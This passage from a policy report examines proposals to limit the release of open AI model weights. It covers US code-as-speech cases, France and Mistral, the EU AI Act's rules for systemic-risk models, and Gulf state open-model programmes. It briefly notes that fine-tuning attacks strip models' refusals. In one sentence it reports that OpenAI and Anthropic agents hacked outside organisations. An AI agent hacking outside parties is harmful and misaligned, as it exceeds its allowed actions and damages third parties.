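The closest U.S. precedents for limits on releasing weights concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing rules for exporting it unlawfully restrained publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it ruled. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City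 Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

The case for free-speech protection is weaker for weights than for source code in one respect. Programmers write source code and read each other's, but nobody can read a model's weights and learn what its makers think. Supporters of protection reply that a model reflects its developers' choices. Eternally Radical Idea, a free-speech newsletter, calls AI models "expressive tools" that let people create and share information, and it objects to the June order on those grounds. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct. But a ban on releasing weights would not censor any particular answer,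 and people could still get answers through an API. Barthold's argument would therefore help opponents of a ban only if courts held that the right to a model's output includes a right to the model.

If the reasoning in *Corley* prevailed, the choice of threshold would matter a great deal. A ban on models that demonstrably help people make biological weapons would target what the models do, whereas a ban on every model above 10^26 FLOP would also catch harmless ones, and a judge could ask why the government had not chosen a narrower rule. The compute threshold is easier for inspectors to check but probably harder to defend in an American court. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In American law, such protections usually mean clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, none of which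 was visible in June.

Courts may not settle the matter in time to help negotiators. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge had been right. A dispute over weights could end the same way if they leaked during the case. A court could also rule against the government after China and others had stopped their own releases. Those states would want a right to resume publishing if an American court struck down the ban.

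## France's case for open models

French governments support open models mainly because they do not want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Publishing weights is one way to avoid that dependence, and having a strong European supplier is another, whether or not that supplier publishes anything. One candidate is Mistral AI, which three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded in 2023. President Emmanuel Macron often treats publishing weights and building a European supplier as one policy, although the two goals would lead to different positions on a release ban.

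### The fear of dependence

In February 2025 Macron called AI a "battle of independence" and urged businesses to buy French and European AI wherever it existed, according to TRT Global's *Emmanuel Macron veut une Europe leader de l’IA*. In an interview the same month, he asked viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT, according to FrenchWeb's *Ce qu'il faut retenir de l'intervention d'Emmanuel Macron*. He said this would strengthen a European champion, "and that's what sovereignty is". But Le Chat is an online service like ChatGPT, and its users never hold the weights, so Macron's example of sovereignty concerned who owned the service rather than whether the model was open.

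After the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, Anne Le Hénanff, the digital minister, said that France's independence and even its survival were at stake, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*. She did not want Europeans to react late, as they had with cloud computing. That week the government said it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French competitor, ChapsVision, and the economy ministry began a campaign to steer large public and private buyers in several countries towards European suppliers.

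The state also buys from Mistral. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its services run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Like a Chinese ministry, a French army unit needs the weights on its own machines, but they do not have to be public.

At a Paris trade fair, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, made the stronger case for publishing models. In Alliancy's *Les modèles ouverts d’IA deviennent une alternative stratégique aux géants du secteur*, he describes a biotech startup that had to turn to open models after its supplier's restrictions stopped part of its work. He says a company should not depend on one supplier's decisions. This applies to a French supplier as much as to an American one, and a small firm lacks an army's bargaining power.

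France depends on foreign chips under either approach. Macron admitted in December that it is very hard to advance without Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). A downloaded model keeps working even if Washington objects, but only on hardware the user already has or can still buy.

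### What the Paris statement said

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025 with India as co-chair. The closing *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) listed among its priorities "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as Reuters quoted it. The phrase does not define "open", and a government could endorse it while forbidding the release of particular weights. Another priority was to avoid market concentration, which is closer to the usual argument for open models. The most practical step was a platform for "public interest AI", which was to support shared data, model development, openness, audits and computing, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The statement covered only civil uses of AI.

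Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris text, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain declined. The American refusal fitted Washington's wider rejection of international AI rules, but Britain's motive was nearly the opposite. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. A government worried about misuse could reasonably find the wording too weak, because it endorses both openness and safety without saying what should happen when they conflict.

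### The bargain over the AI Act

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to place binding duties on every developer of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. That November, in the last weeks of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing the idea. They argued that the law should govern the uses of AI and not the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model and would face no penalties at first.

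French officials feared that the duties would burden Mistral, then seven months old, more than its American rivals. Cédric O, a former digital minister who was advising Mistral, campaigned against the Parliament's approach. In December, negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models, with lighter ones for openly licensed models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. Days later, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. But France endorsed the text with the other member states in February 2024.

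Later that month Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, only as a service, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had often heard Mistral described as an independent European champion that published its work. The episode shows that France had defended the company's freedom to choose whether to publish its models. It doesn't prove that the argument for openness was insincere, and Mistral went on publishing other models.

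### What Mistral publishes and what it keeps

Mistral earns money from both open and closed models. *Mistral AI*, an encyclopedia entry on systems-analysis.ru, describes a mix of downloadable weights, API access, business software and customisation, with licences ranging from very permissive to research-only.

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | service only at release |
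| Medium 3 | May 2025 | weights not published |
| Large 3, 675 billion parameters | December 2025 | weights published, Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | weights published, Apache 2.0 |
| Large 4, about a trillion parameters | October 2026 | weights published, with limits on hosting |

Mistral AI released Large 3 and three smaller models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. It wrote in *Mistral 3* that open release "puts AI in people's hands", and in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) it presented the same licence as part of a continuing commitment. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused the company of "open-washing" because it kept the training data private, which prevented outsiders from checking the models properly. The French company Linagora, which trains its own models on documented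 public data, makes the same distinction between open weights and open source in Alliancy's *L'open source accélère l'IA européenne, les GPU ralentissent sa souveraineté*. The distinction hardly matters for a release ban, which concerns only the weights.

Medium 3 matters more to the question of a ban. Mistral did not release its weights publicly but let business customers run the model on their own machines. These customers get most of what French ministers mean by sovereignty, though they depend on their contracts with Mistral. When it announced Medium 3, Mistral also hinted that a "large" open model would follow within weeks (Willison 2025), but Large 3 appeared seven months later.

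Mistral opened API access to Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, governments and cybersecurity bodies would help test the model in the meantime by attacking it. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. Anyone may run the model, retrain it and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence, so Mistral reserves the hosting income for itself.

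In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which the company says is the highest rate measured among open models. That rate applies to the model as published, before anyone has retrained it. Mistral also concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. The company gives a specialised version only to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, so it already withholds one model partly because of what that model can do.

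The three weeks of testing resemble what a release limit would require, except that Mistral had announced the release deadline before the testing was finished, so the findings could more easily lead to better safeguards than stop the release. France has a public body for such work, the national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA), created in January 2025. It brings together existing state agencies to study risks but has no regulatory powers.

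### France at the head of the G7

In June 2026, days after the American order, France chaired the G7 summit at Evian. Macron, who had complained about regulation in 2023, said there that it had "now become imperative", according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. He wanted governments to regulate the most advanced models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity. He welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He wanted security agencies in the democracies to cooperate directly and promised more money for French AI in case they did not, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026).

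G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. Their joint statement asked officials to assess the effects of frontier AI on finance, productivity and jobs, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Neither is a limit on releasing weights, but the trusted-partners scheme depends on somebody holding the weights and deciding who may use the model.

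Taken literally, Macron's aim is incompatible with publishing the most advanced models, because an authoritarian government can download weights like anyone else. For now he can avoid the contradiction, because publishing Mistral's Large 4 gives Beijing little that Chinese companies do not already offer. The model ranks first among Western open models on the Artificial Analysis index but behind the leading Chinese ones, according to Mistral documentation cited by News.at. If Mistral caught up with the best closed models, as Macron hopes, France would have to choose between his aim and publishing Mistral's best models.

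The choice of forum is another difficulty. China signed the Paris statement but the United States did not, while the Evian meeting included the United States but not China. In December Macron spoke of a coalition of "independent and democratic nations" from Europe to Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Australia, according to Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté*. Such a coalition could share models and testing, but it could not limit the strongest open releases without China.

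### French voices for and against a limit

Some of the pressure for firm international rules comes from the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group in Paris. In September 2025 it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI developer or user may do. Its examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Such a ban would cover publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model, but it would not affect most open models.

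The commission that advised the government on AI strategy in March 2024 favoured openness and also proposed a world AI organisation to evaluate and supervise AI systems. The commission's members included Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, the French-born AI scientist who was then at Meta. Supporters of open models can therefore accept an international body, at least one that begins with evaluation.

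LeCun has long argued against restricting open models. He thinks fears of AI takeover are far-fetched and warns that restrictions would leave a few companies in the United States and China in control of everyone's access to information. Wolf likewise thinks that letting a few companies control what others may do with AI would kill innovation. Neil Zeghidour, a co-founder of the Paris laboratory Kyutai, argues that Mistral's early releases pushed Google, and later OpenAI, to publish models of their own, and that openness attracts researchers.

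These arguments are strongest against a general ban on open models and weaker against a high threshold based on dangerous abilities, because the biotech startup in Wolf's example did not need a model that could attack a power grid. But the fear of concentration applies at any threshold, and China could raise it as easily as France.

### Open weights or a European supplier

French money now goes mainly towards building up a supplier, Mistral. In November 2026 Macron proposed raising about €50 billion over five years and reaching one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, to keep Mistral among the few companies that build frontier models, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). The economy minister, Roland Lescure, calls Mistral "a European champion" and wants public orders to support it. An undated item on a Russian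 news platform reports that Macron called for open-source models and independent infrastructure, but in his more fully reported speeches he talks mostly about investment, electricity, chips and buying European.

The European Future AI Initiative, a research laboratory that France and six other countries launched on 2 December, reflects the same priority. It is to have more than €1 billion in resources, partly as computing time, and its founders say they favour open science. But Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* points out that the launch announcement does not set licences for the laboratory's models or their weights. A government committed to open weights for their own sake would probably have settled the licences before the launch.

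If France's aim is to have a European supplier, a release ban would not necessarily harm its interests. Mistral could still deliver weights privately to ministries, banks and armies, as it did with Medium 3. It might also gain customers, because European companies that now run a free Chinese model on their own machines would need another source for the next generation. But Mistral signed the American industry letter of July 2026, which suggests that it values the freedom to publish more than the customers a ban might bring. Publishing has given the small company an international following.

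France would find a cap on training, as in MIRI's draft treaty, far harder to accept than a release ban, which would let it keep building. Guancha reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia GB300 chips in its own European data centre. By the draft's rule of thumb, that many chips would pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days even if each did no more work than an H100. Macron's gigawatt would be pointless under such a treaty, and France would have agreed to stop before it had caught up.

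But the ban would make France depend on a domestic supplier that it is still trying to build. Today a French company that finds Mistral's model too weak can download a better one from China. Under a ban it would have to use Mistral or an American service of the kind that foreigners lost access to in June. A French government would therefore have reason to ask for a threshold well above today's open models, a right for European customers to hold weights privately, and a guarantee that no signatory could cut off the others. The first two could be settled in drafting, but the third would require Washington to give up its power to cut off foreign users, which it has only just begun to use.

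## How the EU AI Act treats the most capable open models

France and the other 26 members of the European Union already share a law, the AI Act, that sets conditions on the open release of models above a capability threshold. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of these rules, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

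### Where the exemption ends

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties, and Article 54 gives providers based outside the EU a fifth. The Act waives three of the five for providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The waiver "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

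| Duty | Article | Open model below the line | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | 53(1)(a) | waived | applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | waived | applies |
| Policy on respecting copyright | 53(1)(c) | applies | applies |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | applies | applies |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | 54 | waived | applies |
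| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | 55 | none | applies |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law can drop some paperwork for open models because published weights already make them fairly transparent. The duties on training data and copyright remain because the weights reveal little about either.

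Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 was below the threshold in January 2026, and the largest Chinese training runs had reached about twice the threshold by October.

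Under the Commission's method for counting computation, a provider that distills a model need not include the computation used to train the parent model. A developer could therefore distill a capable model from a much larger one and stay below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate the new model as posing systemic risk.

The omnibus law of 2026, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change any of these rules. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 53 are not marked. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The omnibus also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

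### What counts as open source

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the waiver. The Commission's guidelines require a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence fails if it limits the model to research, requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or requires a commercial licence for particular uses. On a plain reading, the licence on Mistral's Large 4 would fail, because a company needs Mistral's permission to offer it as a service. Mistral's Large 3, under Apache 2.0, would pass the licence test.

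A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A cautious developer can therefore include such a restriction and keep the waiver, though licence terms will not deter criminals.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

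### One model, before and after publication

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0. That much computation is five times the EU's threshold but half the one in China's draft export rules.

Suppose the company has also signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that gives providers one way to show they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps and deadlines for meeting the broad duties of Article 55. A provider that does not sign must show the AI Office that it meets the same duties in other ways, and can expect more questions.

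The company's duties begin before training. It must estimate the computation in advance and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent in the estimate, but even the low end of that range, 3.5 × 10^25, is far above the threshold. The company may argue that its model will not match the most advanced ones, and a developer several months behind the best closed models might well do so. It would have to prove this without relying on planned safeguards, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided.

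Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release, the company must complete a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards each one requires. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities. The Commission's list of large-scale harms includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company must also bring in independent evaluators or justify not using them. Until it publishes the weights, it must protect them against theft.

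Under the Code, the company may then release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. If it does not, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and assess the risks again. By release day it must give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. It also needs a representative in the EU and all the documents that Article 53 requires, because its open licence no longer exempts it.

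Uploading the weights counts as putting the model on the EU market, and under the guidelines the provider is the company, not Hugging Face. Afterwards the company must watch for misuse, keep its report current and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. Once it learns its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

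### Duties that publication makes harder

Publication weakens risk mitigation most, because an open developer can rely only on safeguards built into the model. Samwald and colleagues ask for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, which train a model further to remove its refusals. This is a demanding standard. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. If a model's risks were acceptable only because it had learned to refuse, a signatory that took the Code seriously could not publish the weights. As a partial remedy, the Code suggests holding back the weights at first and giving vetted users API access.

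Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For the model in the example, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever does it would normally have no duties to the AI Office. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, before it publishes the model.

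Developers of open models cannot see what people do with them on their own machines, so monitoring and incident reporting are patchy. Samwald and colleagues list some methods that still work, such as searching public forums and known malware, offering rewards for finding faults, and giving users a way to report problems. But the deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen with an open model.

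Outside evaluation is easier for open models, though. Signatories must give independent researchers free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and they can do so by publishing the weights.

The Code's duty to protect a model's weights ends once they are public, since they can no longer be stolen. The duty also does not apply to any model weaker than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. When a developer in China or anywhere else releases a strong open model, signatories therefore no longer have to protect their weaker ones. This makes sense if an attacker could download something better, but it also means that each new open release lowers the level of protection the Code requires of closed developers.

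### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Models that reached the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

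A recall would achieve much less for an open model than for a closed one. The company in the example could delete its page on Hugging Face, and many European businesses would probably stop using the model, but the copies already downloaded would keep working. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. An order to hold back an open-weight model could contain it only at that stage.

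So far the Commission appears only to have asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies keep their leading models closed.

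The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That duty applies to all open models above the Act's minimum computing scale for a general-purpose model, so some of these companies may be open developers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, says Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests. The Commission has not named them, and a request does not mean it has found a breach. No report describes an order to restrict or withdraw an open model.

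Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, possibly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that have not yet reached the market. This doubt does not arise with open release, because posting the weights puts the model on the market.

### How far the Act could serve as a model for a treaty

The Act shows that 27 governments, including France's, could agree on conditions for open release. Treaty drafters could copy several of its features. The Commission can update the threshold without asking parliaments to vote again. The Act applies to foreign developers who publish in Europe, and they must give notice when they know a large model is coming, often before training starts. Regulators must protect the trade secrets they see. This would matter to China, whose draft export rules cover some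 of the same material.

The Act does not ban the release of weights, however capable the model, or require developers to get approval before publishing. Under the Code of Practice, the developer sets its own risk levels and decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office receives the full report on release day, or up to fifteen working days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. Officials could therefore receive the complete justification for an open model three weeks after its release, too late to stop it. A limit on releasing weights would require the evidence early enough for someone other than the developer to refuse.

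Most signatories also gave up less by agreeing to the Act than China would under a release ban. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have systemic-risk duties. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so most EU governments were setting conditions for other countries' companies. France was the main exception, and it bargained for lighter rules. The Act's passage is therefore good evidence that states that mostly use open models will accept conditions on them, but much weaker evidence about states whose companies publish the strongest ones.

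The Act's enforcement would be harder to copy in a treaty. The Commission can fine companies and remove models from a market that developers want to sell in, and its decisions bind every member state. A treaty between the United States and China would have no such authority above it. The Act also has a gap. If a developer releases a model abroad and clearly excludes the EU, the duties pass to the company that builds the model into a product sold in Europe, but Europeans could still download the weights. A release treaty could have the same problem if a state stayed outside it, and the treaty's members could not solve it by fining their own companies.

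## The Gulf states as producers of open models

The governments of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all fund open models. Like France, they want AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. But France has a private company to support, while in the Gulf state institutes and state-owned companies do most of the development. The Gulf states depend on American chips, and the US government sets and revises the terms of supply.

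### The programmes

The Technology Innovation Institute, one of Abu Dhabi's two developers of open models, belongs to the emirate's government and published its first Falcon models in 2023. Falcon 180B, released that September, was among the strongest open models of its day. The institute trained its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. In 2024 the government promised $300 million for a foundation to support Falcon's open development, but the largest model in the institute's 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

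The other developer is the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university. Its K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The first K2 Think, in 2025, was a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On 3 September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM, IFM published the training data, code and methods along with the weights. A month later IFM and the company Inception42 built Jais 3, a set of Arabic models, on top of K2 Horizon.

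Saudi Arabia's programme began with ALLaM, a family of Arabic models from the state's data and AI authority, which published a seven-billion-parameter version in 2025. HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has since taken over ALLaM. In August HUMAIN (2026) announced plans to offer ALLaM through Microsoft's AI platforms, which would make it available to American cloud customers without HUMAIN necessarily publishing anything more. On 3 September HUMAIN (2026) presented its most ambitious model, humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax built it by further training a version of its own M3 model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. HUMAIN offered humain-m3 as a research preview and planned to publish the weights in October, after safety training.

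Qatar's model, Fanar, comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of a state-funded university. One of its two original versions has seven billion parameters, and the other has nine billion and builds on Google's open Gemma 2.

The table gives one release from each family.

| Family | Developer | Release | Largest model | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | Falcon-H1, May 2025 | 34 billion | weights published, institute's own licence |
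| K2 | MBZUAI, UAE | K2 Horizon, September 2026 | 375 billion | weights, data and code published, Apache 2.0 |
| Jais | MBZUAI and Inception42, UAE | Jais 3, October 2026 | 375 billion | open models built on K2 Horizon |
| ALLaM | HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | preview, 2025 | 7 billion | weights published |
| humain-m3 | MiniMax for HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | preview, September 2026 | 428 billion | weights planned under MiniMax's licence |
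| Fanar | Qatar Computing Research Institute | first version, December 2024 | 9 billion | weights published |

### How far they are from the frontier

None of these models is at the frontier, though K2 Horizon comes closest. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave its largest version a score of 47 on its Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed the index four days later, so the score cannot be compared with those of models tested since. MBZUAI claims to lead only in the size classes of its three smallest models. It says it designed the largest to compete with leading open-weight models, which trail the leading closed ones.

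Saudi Arabia is harder to place because its strongest model, humain-m3, is a Chinese model with a great deal of Arabic added. HUMAIN reports that humain-m3 had the highest average of the leading models it tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. These are the company's own tests of skill in one language, so they are little evidence of ability in coding, science or hacking. They also do not show that Saudi engineers could build a model of that size themselves. Qatar's Fanar is much less capable, in a class of models that run on a good laptop.

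Because of these distances, a ban on releasing models as capable as today's best closed ones would affect the leading Chinese developers first and MBZUAI some time later, if it keeps up its pace, and might not affect Qatar for years. A limit on training computation could affect MBZUAI sooner. Only 23 billion of K2 Horizon's 375 billion parameters work on any given token, so by the same rule of thumb the model would pass MIRI's ceiling after about seven trillion tokens, which is not many for a model of its size. It would need more than 70 trillion to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Emirates could therefore keep their programme at its present size under the European threshold for now, but probably not under MIRI's.

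### What openness gives them

The first benefit the Gulf states get from releasing open models is standing in AI. In WAM's Arabic report, Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, describes the UAE as a country that decided to build AI "instead of waiting for it to arrive". An open model from Abu Dhabi gets attention as soon as researchers can download and test it, whereas a closed one would first have to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. MBZUAI also publishes its training data, which sets it apart from the Chinese companies, which keep theirs private. Xing told Reuters that he wanted to establish "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like".

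Arabic is the second reason, and I think the strongest. More than 400 million people speak it, in quite different dialects, and foreign developers have little commercial reason to cover them all. Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, calls the language "significantly underrepresented at the frontier of artificial intelligence". The Jais developers used training data in dialects from the Gulf to North Africa, and their speech model transcribes dialects from 19 Arab countries, according to Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*.

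The coverage also serves the third purpose, influence among states that cannot train their own models. A ministry in Tunis or Khartoum that wants an Arabic system it can run itself might well start from Jais. Richard Morton, IFM's executive director, presents the models as something the UAE's investment "can deliver for the Arabic-speaking world". Officials do not call this influence, and the same caution applies here as to China's hopes of exporting its norms.

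Saudi Arabia receives models under the same strategy. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the analyst Chen Jing, who says that MiniMax has become the foundation for a foreign country's own model, whereas Chinese companies used to sell finished products. Chen thinks the Saudis gain infrastructure they can control and upgrade. They can control what they already have, but they depend on MiniMax for the next upgrade unless they learn to do the work themselves.

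The Gulf states would keep most of these benefits under a release ban that applied only above a high threshold, because transcribing Moroccan Arabic requires no dangerous abilities and K2 Horizon's smaller models are meant for watches and phones. But a ban would hurt their standing, which depends on being seen to publish models close to the best.

MBZUAI's way of publishing would also complicate a ban on releasing weights. Reuters reports that the K2 Horizon release includes intermediate checkpoints and everything else researchers need to retrace the training and reproduce the results. If a treaty forbade only the publication of finished weights, MBZUAI could still publish the data, code and method, and anyone with enough chips could recreate the weights. Such a treaty would stop a lone criminal but not a state or a large company. Drafters would have to decide whether to ban publishing the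 data, code and method too, which would come much closer to restricting ordinary scientific publication.

### The terms on which the chips arrive

The UAE has the most generous terms. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) into effect on 10 July. It lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption also covers two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and the cloud company Core42. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, are exempt too, along with their subsidiaries.

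The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. According to the rule's explanation, the two must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again to keep their supply. The condition is striking because the Emirati government speaks of building its own AI, and G42 is the country's best-known AI company.

The July rule doesn't name MBZUAI or the Technology Innovation Institute. It excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies, but it is unclear whether a public university counts as an agency. If it does not, MBZUAI would need a licence or could rent computing from companies on the list. It should have many providers to choose from. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) mentions the planned American-Emirati campus of five gigawatts, five times the capacity Macron wants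 for Mistral by 2028. But much of the campus will belong to, or serve, American firms.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no such list. The rule that took effect on 19 November restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Both countries have long been in one of these groups, which BIS uses to control missile technology. But Washington has granted individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN and G42 each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each limit is about nine times the number of chips Mistral used to train Large 4, so the licence requirement is less of an obstacle to a large training run than it appears.

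The November rule also controls what happens to chips after delivery. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule's limit on renting computing power to these companies can apply to chips that are already installed, if the operator later changes how it uses them. Centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

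HUMAIN has the most reason to study the details of the November rule. If MiniMax's engineers trained a successor to humain-m3 on American chips in Riyadh and used more than the permitted amount, the data centre would need a licence. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American technology partnerships. The rule makes it harder to combine the two in one data centre.

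### Whether Washington could decide the Gulf position

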